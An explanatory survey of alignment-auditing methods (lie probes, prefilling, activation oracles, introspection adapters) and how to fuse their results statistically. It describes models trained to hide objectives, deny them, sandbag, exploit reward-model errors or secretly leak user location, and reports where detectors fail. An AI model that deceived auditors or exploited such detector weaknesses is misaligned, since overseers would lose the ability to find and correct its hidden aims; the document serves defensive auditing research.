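# Combining evidence from several AI auditing methods into one verdict

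## What does an AI audit look for, and what do its methods report?

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not intend. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They learn from large amounts of text and then from further training, or fine-tuning, on examples and rewards. Developers choose the data and the rewards but do not write the resulting behaviour themselves, so a model can pick up habits or aims that nobody wanted. AI companies now use audits when they assess their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and deployment. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on automated auditors, which are language models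 that question other language models before release.

No single audit method is conclusive. An auditor typically has several weak signals, such as a suspicious score or an odd sentence, and must combine them into one judgement about the model. How well this can work depends first on what each signal measures.

### Why asking the model is not enough

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compare a model with a hidden objective to a corporate spy who does the job well while pursuing a private agenda. One would expect good conduct from both the spy and an honest employee. The paper defines a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. "Hidden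 behaviour" is a broader term for any behaviour or objective that a model has but denies or does not disclose.

An audit looks for a model's motives as well as its behavior, and the researchers' own test case shows why. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. Fictional documents in the training data described 52 errors that these graders supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. Putting chocolate in the wrong recipe is odd but harmless, but the motive behind it matters more because it predicts what the model will do when it learns of a new error in the graders.

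The obvious way to audit a model is to question it. The main weakness of this approach, according to *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), is that models can lie. Even an honest model can give wrong or incomplete answers. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models often give unreliable accounts of their own behaviour, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) says it is likely that a model could have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

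Auditors therefore use methods that can find evidence despite the model's denial. Black-box methods require only sending text to the model and reading its replies. White-box methods also require access to the model's internal computations, which outside auditors often lack.

### Model organisms

To test an audit method, researchers need cases where the right answer is known. Real cases of highly capable models with hidden aims are not available for this purpose, so researchers deliberately train models to have a known hidden behaviour. These are called model organisms, a term from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice in place of harder subjects.

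In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give advice that fits a female user while denying that it knows the user's gender, and another to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Many of the models readily confessed after this training, so the researchers trained the models a second time not to confess.

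The known answer can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues point out that if researchers train a model to assert that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, in which case the assertion is not a lie and a lie detector should not flag it. For their own model organisms, they kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise.

### Linear probes

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the text or of the model's state, such as lying. In the most studied form, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it, the probe is a logistic regression on the activations at a single layer and token. *Beyond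 Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the formula:

P(deception) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose h had only three entries, 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 1 = 2.0, and σ turns that into 0.88. Real activation lists have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

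The probe's weights come from training examples. In one method, Cooney and colleagues pair factual statements with instructions either to be honest or to deceive, record the activations in both conditions, and fit a classifier that separates them. To score a new answer, they average the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a model's replies to ordinary instructions. They also train a second probe on a follow-up question. They ask the model "did you lie in the last message?", and the probe reads the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no.

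A lie probe is trained to detect lies, not hidden objectives themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues train theirs on "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes to be false, and exclude statements that are true but misleading. Such a probe helps an audit when the hidden behaviour leads the model to say something false, and is most useful when the model denies having the behaviour. If two models give the same denial word for word, one truthfully and the other not, nobody can tell the denials apart from the text, but the models' activations may differ.

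### Prefilling

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Prefilling exploits this by having the auditor write the first words of the answer, which the model then continues as if they were its own. Cywiński and colleagues ask for the secret and start the reply with "My secret is:". A model that would have opened with a refusal is then less likely to refuse, because a refusal is an unlikely way to finish that sentence.

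One team of auditors who worked on the chocolate model used a subtler opening. They started the reply inside what looked like a private scratchpad, with the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Among the samples that Marks and colleagues chose as illustrations, one mentions chocolate, another mentions reward models, and a third mentions flaws in the training process. Prefilling produces a lot of text, which a person or another language model has to read and judge. The auditor also has to guess which openings are worth trying. Some auditing tools use a second language model to write many openings and collect the results.

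A difficulty with this method's evidence is that a model given the words "My secret is:" will complete the sentence even if it has no secret.

### Activation readouts

Activation readouts translate activations into words or named features that an auditor can read. They may reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can detect only the property its makers chose in advance.

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens. A language model's last step converts the activations of its final layer into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer and lists the most probable tokens. These can include words that the model represents at that layer but suppresses before output.

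Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break down an activation list into a small number of active features from a very large dictionary (Marks and colleagues used one with a million entries). Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active. Since some features are active almost everywhere, Cywiński and colleagues rank features by average strength multiplied by a penalty for being common. In one illustration from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model whose secret word is "smile" gives hints without writing the word, and the feature for "smile" is strongly active on several tokens of its reply.

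An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations, then inserts them into the oracle's computation at placeholder positions in a new prompt, next to a plain-English question such as "What is the secret word?" The oracle answers in ordinary sentences. It learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predicting the words around the recorded passage.

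Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a newer, related method that works without being asked a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and the two are trained to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original. Anthropic has used the method in pre-release audits, but it cautions that the explanations can be wrong and tries to corroborate them with independent methods before fully trusting them.

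An auditor can turn a worded readout into a number by restricting the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and compares how strongly the oracle favours each word. It then repeats the question with the options swapped to cancel any effect of their order.

### Trained self-report

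The last method also asks the model about itself, but first modifies it to make a truthful answer more likely. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, training a known behaviour into each. One copy plays down fire risks, for example, and another adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour in the first person. Further training favours accurate reports over invented ones. To audit a new model built on the same base, they attach the adapter and ask the model about its behaviour. Because the answers vary, they sometimes collect 100 of them and have another language model remove duplicates and rank the five behaviours most likely to be real.

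*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead trains a separate adapter for each audited model from that model's own fine-tuning data, so the auditor needs access to that data. Li and colleagues fine-tune a model on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They hope that a model trained to admit small errors will also admit hidden objectives.

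### One transcript or the whole model

These results differ in kind, and no common scale comes with them.

| Method | What comes back | What it describes | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A number | One answer in one transcript | Where to put the threshold |
| Prefilling | Sampled text | One continuation of one opening | Whether the text reveals anything or merely completes the sentence |
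| Activation readout | Words or named features | Activations at chosen tokens | Whether the description is accurate and relevant |
| Trained self-report | A first-person statement | Usually the model's general behaviour | Whether the behaviour is real or invented |

An audit reaches a conclusion about a model, but most of this evidence is about single transcripts, so the auditor needs a rule for getting from one to the other. A careless rule can produce wrong verdicts even when the detector is good. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts, and an auditor fails any model with at least one flag in 200 transcripts. If the errors were independent, a clean model would fail with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sample size also has to be judged by the number of models, since five thousand transcripts from ten models provide a lot of evidence about those ten but little about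 how the method would do on an eleventh.

### Whether something is wrong, and what it is

Li and colleagues separate two aims that are easily confused. The first is to classify whether a model has a hidden objective, and the second is to identify that objective. A lie probe helps mainly with the first. A prefilled confession or an oracle's description can help with both, though a vivid description of the wrong behaviour may mislead the auditor.

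Much of the testing of audit tools concerns the second aim. In *AuditBench*, an investigator agent (a language model that runs an audit with a set of tools) questions a target and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeds if any guess is right. All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures how well the agent identifies a problem that is known to exist. It doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none, which a developer also needs to know when deciding on a release.

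### Measures of accuracy

For the yes-or-no question, two rates describe a method at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of clean cases passed. A method that flags 60% of bad cases and 10% of clean ones therefore has a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Cooney and colleagues prefer this measure because it does not change with the mix of bad and clean cases in a test set.

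AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that the method scores a random bad case above a random clean one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats it as a measure of ranking, with 1 for perfect separation. As with balanced accuracy, 0.5 means guessing. The two measures can differ widely. If every bad case scores 0.4 and every clean case 0.1, the AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the method flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

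None of these figures gives the probability that a flagged model is actually bad. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common bad cases are before any test. The link between them is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result for a bad model divided by its probability for a clean one. For a flag, this is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, so the method above has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If 1 model in 50 has a hidden behaviour, the odds before the test are 1 to 49, and after a flag they are 6 to 49, a probability of about 11%. Among 1,000 such models, the method flags 12 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 clean ones, so about 11% of the 110 flagged models are bad. If the method raises no flag, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44,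 and the probability falls from 2% to roughly 0.9%.

The same rule applies to results that are not numbers. Suppose a model confesses after an auditor writes the opening words of its reply. However incriminating the confession sounds, its strength as evidence depends on how many times more often that opening produces a confession from models with a hidden behaviour than from clean ones. An auditor who has never tried the opening on clean models can only guess at that ratio.

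## How reliable is each method on its own?

Researchers have tested every method described above on only a small number of model organisms with hidden behaviours. They have measured false-positive rates much less often. Several of those rates come from honest answers by models that also conceal something, and a clean model may behave differently.

### Lie probes

Two studies published in 2026 tested lie probes on many of the same model organisms. In June, Cooney and colleagues found that most detectors did little better than guessing. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on some organisms. The results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the headline figures use different measures.

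Cooney and colleagues trained seven hidden behaviours into two versions of Qwen, an openly available language model, which produced 13 usable model organisms. One assumes that every user is a woman, another invents citations when asked about AI safety, and a third deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. Each organism mentions its behaviour in its written reasoning and then denies it in its answer. The researchers asked each organism about the behaviour it has and about behaviours it doesn't have. For example, they also asked the organism that assumes a gender whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. A good detector flags the false denials and passes the honest answers.

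They compared these results with a simpler test, in which ordinary models follow instructions to lie about trivia. The three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning did much worse on the trained organisms than on the simpler test. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
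| Probe on the follow-up "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Pattern of yes/no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that judges the organism's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure overstates its reliability, because the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The detector would have much less evidence to use if a model left its plans out of its reasoning.

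The detectors failed for at least two reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model written instructions to behave like the gender organisms, the follow-up probe still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened it. The probe on the answer performed close to chance even on the instructed model, which suggests it never learned to recognise this style of lie.

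Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the seven behaviours on one of the two Qwen versions and added an eighth organism, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. They removed the written reasoning, appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No". They tested whether the probe could distinguish an organism's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of other organisms' goals. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism, which is also difficult for other methods.

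One difference between the studies is their training data. Cooney and colleagues trained their follow-up probe on each organism's own answers to one type of question, which country a famous city is in. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 163,016 transcripts, mostly written by other models, from 28 families of examples. The transcripts include false answers to factual questions, lies told in games and misreported tool results.

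The probes also differ in design. The earlier one reads a single layer at a single token, while the later one is a small transformer, the type of network language models are built on, that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on AUROC, using honest answers to control questions as the clean cases, and found medians of 0.75 for the earlier probe and 0.94 for theirs. They estimate that design explains between half and all of this gap, depending on which layer a single-layer probe reads. They did not separate the effects of the remaining differences. The 0.94 is also somewhat inflated because the transcripts for this comparison still included the written reasoning, where the organism states its goal.

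A complicated probe may not be necessary. In the main test, simple linear probes averaged over several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the transformer. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from using more than one layer.

Much of the remaining contrast disappears when the probes are scored at a threshold, which an auditor would need to use. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each organism's threshold so that the probe flagged at most 2% of its honest denials, and the probe then caught a median of 40% of the lies. That is a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69, not far above the 0.65 that the earlier probe reached with a similarly strict threshold. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different clean answers. The later figure also benefits from a threshold fitted to answers already known to be honest, which an auditor of a new model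 would not have.

A 40% true-positive rate with 2% false positives is still useful, since it gives a flagged denial a likelihood ratio of about 20. On the maths organism, however, the probe caught only 5% of the lies, for a ratio of 2.5. The strength of a flag as evidence therefore depends on which behaviour the model is hiding, which the auditor does not know.

### The model's own preference for yes or no

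Another way to detect lies is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". The comparison can be informative even if the model always says "Yes". This method needs only next-token probabilities, with no training data or access to activations. In the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, and it caught a median of 39% of lies at the 2% threshold. The two methods' results sometimes differed widely on individual organisms.

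Probes did better on falsehoods that researchers had not planted. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive topics, and Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 questions on such topics. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every type of probe they tried had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The yes/no preference had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96 across the Qwen models.

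This experiment is also a better test of false alarms, because the researchers set the threshold in advance on other data, aiming to flag 5% of honest answers. On the larger Qwen models, two of the probes, including the transformer, flagged 86–100% of the deceptive answers and at most 4% of the honest ones. On the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, these probes flagged most of the honest answers too, so a threshold that works on one model can fail badly on another, even within the same family.

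A probe's results also depend on what the model believes at that moment. The cloud-provider organism has its hidden goal only when its instructions mark the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials in that setting and 2% when the instructions marked the user as a free customer, although the model's weights were identical. The low rate was correct, since the organism has no hidden goal with free customers. But an auditor who tested only the free-customer setting would have found almost nothing.

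### Prefilling and related tools

Most of the evidence on prefilling comes from AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. Its 56 target models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours, instilled in one of two ways, and one of two methods was used to train it not to confess.

The researchers instilled a behaviour by training models on either 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers observed it. They then collected prompts that made the model confess and rewrote the confessions into harmless replies. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies (supervised fine-tuning) and the others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalised the original confessions and made the models harder to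 question.

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in each configuration it had one additional tool. It ran 16 times on every target with every tool, with ten guesses each time. These are the overall success rates in the latest version of the benchmark:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
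| Writing the user's next message, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many openings | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. The second technique makes it write the next message as if it were the user. Both may reveal things the target has learned to hide only when it speaks as the assistant. For example, one target gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. When it was made to write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

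Prefilling improved the results only when a second model supplied the openings for the target's replies. Agents that had to write their own openings did no better than agents that could only chat, partly because they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. A prefilling result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many openings the auditor tried and how varied they were.

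The gains were also concentrated on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those targets after supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% after KTO. On targets trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues say it is unknown which kind of target best represents the difficulty of auditing future models. Until that is known, the overall averages are weak evidence of how a tool would do on a model that acquired its aim by accident.

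AuditBench has no clean targets, so it cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate for any of these tools. It also does not penalize wrong guesses, so a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones can count as a success.

Some evidence suggests that false accusations would be a problem. Honesty steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to push it towards honest answers, but the steered targets often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Prefilling can go wrong in a similar way, because a model can follow a prefilled admission with a convincing falsehood. Li and colleagues gave a model a secret task and an innocent cover story to tell if questioned. OpenAI's interface did not allow them to prefill the reply itself, so they used a weaker technique. They wrote an earlier turn in which the model appeared to admit to a secret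 objective, then asked it for details. This recovered none of the true details on any of four tasks, and on one task the model told the cover story 72% of the time.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether organisms in a second set of AuditBench targets, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, clearly show their stated behaviour. Under criteria set in advance, each organism had to show the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the untrained model. Only 7 of 13 passed, so in studies that use the Qwen set, an auditor who fails to find a behaviour may sometimes be right. The success rates above come from the larger Llama targets, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did.

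### Activation readouts

Readouts have succeeded most clearly when the hidden information is a single fact. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on the models that hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, against 52%. The oracle needed only a single question, while the earlier methods needed pipelines tuned to each task.

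These gains mostly did not carry over to broader audits. On AuditBench, five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and then given supervised fine-tuning against confessing. On targets trained with KTO, the same tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped in some cases. One target expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs by prefilling with a second model, so the evidence was also available without reading activations.

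An oracle can also serve as a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked one "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" about the same denials they gave their probe. Its median AUROC was 0.94, and it caught a median of 43% of lies at the 2% threshold. That is slightly better than the probe, but the comparison is uneven because the oracle read all 64 layers of the model and the whole input, and it takes far more compute to run.

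### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

An oracle gives fluent answers whether or not it has found anything, so an auditor needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to assign a confidence to each answer. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each oracle and method.

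Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 does not work. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence than an incorrect one. For the stated numbers it was between 0.40 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

Repeating the question gives a much better measure of confidence. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers with some randomness, took the most common one, and used its share of the 20 as the confidence. In one example, the oracle's reported confidence was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, but the right answer appeared in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in only 10%. At the default level of randomness, the AUROC of this agreement score ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 across oracles.

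Agreement can also serve as a rough probability that an answer is right, though its accuracy varies. The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence. If answers with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, that group's gap is 20 points. At the default level of randomness, the average gap was between 6 and 18 points. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better level for each oracle.

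The best results came from giving the oracle a list of the 20 candidate words and comparing the probability it assigned to each. Accuracy rose from 22–43% with free answers to 53–65%, and the AUROC of the confidence was between 0.92 and 0.96. The oracles evidently contained more information than their free answers showed. Most of their wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list ruled out.

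The list method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective usually doesn't have. Torrielli and colleagues describe this case as the hardest and the most important for auditing. The method also always returns one of the candidates, so it would name a word even for a clean model. Its confidence might be low in that case, but the experiment did not test this because every model in it had a secret word. Its calibration figures therefore give the chance that an answer is right for a model that has a secret word.

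### Trained self-report

The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues have the highest success rate reported on AuditBench. With an adapter as its extra tool, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs. The researchers report 53% for the next-best tool, but text completion reaches 58.0% in the benchmark's latest version, so the lead may be only one percentage point. Without the agent, the adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 targets at least some of the time.

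The adapter also worked on some models unlike those in its training. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally otherwise. In 57.8% of attempts, the adapter's five best guesses included that the model complies with harmful requests, though none mentioned the cipher. On a reconstruction of the chocolate model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 grader errors that the model exploits, compared with 2 when the model answered without it. The adapter's answers never included the model's aim of pleasing its graders, so an auditor would have had to infer that from the list of odd habits.

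False reports are the method's main problem. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate and say that the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set when a model has none of them. The problem is worst on the original model, before any behaviour has been added, which is the closest their study comes to a clean case. They describe the problem but do not give a figure.

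The adapter's results do give a likelihood ratio for a narrower question, whether a model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that do sandbag, and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench targets, which do not. The likelihood ratio is 33.0 / 15.8, or about 2.1, so one such claim should roughly double the odds that a model is sandbagging. That is weak evidence, although ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these two sandbagging models reliably.

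How often the adapter reports harmful behaviour also depends on its training examples. When the researchers included models with harmless behaviours in its training, its rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the harmless examples made it less likely to report anything harmful. If so, some of its success on a benchmark where every target is harmful may come from a general tendency to report harm. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, an introspection adapter's report rate also varied across eight other fine-tuned models, from 0.00 to 1.00.

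Self-report fine-tuning performs much better, but on an easier problem. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to admit factual mistakes, then gave it tasks with a secret objective that it was told to keep confidential. In one task, it had to organise a day trip while also sharing the user's location with an outside address. When questioned afterwards, the trained model almost always admitted to having a secret objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1. Without this training, the model never admitted anything and scored 0.

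In the study's clean cases, where the same model did the same tasks with no secret objective, it falsely confessed 0–1% of the time. When it did have an objective, follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The result held on three of the four tasks when the model also had a cover story.

In all of these tests, however, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could confess just by repeating that text. An objective acquired in training is not written out for the model, which may be unable to describe it. The result shows that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to disclose what is in its instructions. It provides little evidence about whether the model can recognise its own learned objectives, which an introspection adapter is meant to bring out.

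### Error rates by method

| Method | Best evidence | Known false-positive rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie probe | Median AUROC of 0.91 on eight organisms, with 40% of lies caught (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | At most 2% on the same organisms' honest denials, by choice of threshold; up to 4% on political questions for larger Qwen models | Thresholds can fail on a new model, and the probe misses goals that are inactive during the test |
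| Yes/no preference | Median AUROC of 0.91, with 39% of lies caught (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | At most 2%, as for the probe | Less accurate than probes on political falsehoods |
| Prefilling with a second model | 51.6% on AuditBench, against 35.5% for chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | None published | Little or no gain on the hardest targets |
| Text completion with a second model | 58.0% on AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | None published | Works mainly on models trained on documents |
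| Logit lens and sparse autoencoders | Occasional successes on AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | None published | Little benefit on average |
| Activation oracle | Median AUROC of 0.94 as a lie detector (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | At most 2% as a lie detector, by choice of threshold; none published for free answers about clean models | Its stated confidence is useless (Torrielli and colleagues) |
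| Introspection adapter | 59% on AuditBench (Shenoy and colleagues) | 15.8% of responses for claims of sandbagging; "high" on the original model, with no figure | Reports behaviours from its own training |
| Self-report fine-tuning | F1 score of 0.98 on four tasks (Li and colleagues) | 0–1% of runs without a secret objective | Tested only on objectives in the model's instructions |

The rates for probes and oracles are per answer, and those for self-report are per response or per run, so none of these figures is the share of clean models that a full audit would wrongly fail. Even if a tool raised no false alarms on 20 independent clean models, its true false-alarm rate per model could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

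## Which rules can turn several results into one?

A fusion rule turns the results of several methods into one score or decision. Engineers developed much of the theory for networks of cheap sensors that report to a central receiver. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard reports, in which a sensor sends only yes or no, from soft reports, in which it sends a graded score. Soft reports usually allow better decisions, because a hard yes doesn't show whether the sensor barely crossed its threshold or far exceeded it.

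An auditor with four methods has the same problem as the receiver. The calculations below assume that the methods' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is bad or clean, one method's result gives no information about another's. If the errors are correlated, many of the combined figures can greatly overstate the certainty of the verdict.

### Turning text into a score

Fusion rules need flags or numbers, but readouts and self-reports produce text. One solution, mentioned earlier, is to restrict the answer to two options. From an oracle's answer to "Did the assistant respond truthfully?", Hollinsworth and colleagues computed

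score = P("No") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the oracle gives "No" a probability of 0.3 and "Yes" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.75. This score is like a probe's, and the auditor still has to test the oracle on known cases to learn what it means, because it is not the probability that the model lied.

The score also depends on how the auditor words the question. In one check in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the recorded activations included the words that gave the model's answer. From the same activations, an oracle identified the answer in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" A negative result therefore means little unless the auditor has tried the same wording on a case with a known answer.

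Another solution is to have a second language model judge the text. Shenoy and colleagues used a judge that scored the accuracy of each self-report from 1 to 10, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* used one that marked whether a report matched a one-sentence description of the planted behaviour. Both judges were given the correct answer. In a real audit, where the correct answer is unknown, the judge can only apply a looser test, such as whether the text describes anything the developers would not want. That test is much easier to pass. On models where introspection adapters almost never described the real behaviour, more than 95% of the adapters' reports described a wrong one. A judge looking for any oddity could have counted those reports as evidence.

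The confidence that an oracle writes as a number is useless. Torrielli and colleagues got a better signal by making their oracles choose one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and using the probability of "very high" as the score. This score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81.

Whichever score the auditor chooses, the last step is to run the same procedure on models known to be bad and models known to be clean, then set a threshold. This gives a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. The auditor can then use a self-report in a fusion rule in the same way as a probe.

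### Counting flags

Suppose 1% of models have a hidden behaviour, and four methods have the following invented rates for whole models rather than single transcripts.

| Method | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio if it flags | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| Prefilling | 35% | 2% | 17.5 | 0.66 |
| Readout | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
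| Self-report | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |

The simplest rules count flags and fail the model if at least k of the n methods flag it. With k = 1, any flag is enough, and with k = n, all the methods must agree. If tᵢ is the true-positive rate of method i, and the methods are independent, then

"any" catches 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…(1 − tₙ)

"all" catches t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ

To get the share of clean models flagged, the auditor uses the same formulas with false-positive rates in place of true-positive rates. For "any", the share of bad models caught is 1 − 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 94.8%, and the share of clean models flagged is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 33.0%. For rules that require more than one flag but not all four, the auditor adds the probabilities of every combination with enough flags.

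| Flags required | Bad models caught | Clean models flagged | Probability that a flagged model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("any") | 94.8% | 33.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 3.9% | 16% |
| 3 | 32.7% | 0.16% | 67% |
| 4 ("all") | 6.3% | 0.002% | 97% |

If 100 of 10,000 models were bad, the "any" rule would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 3,264 clean models. The "all" rule would flag almost no clean models but miss 94 of the bad ones.

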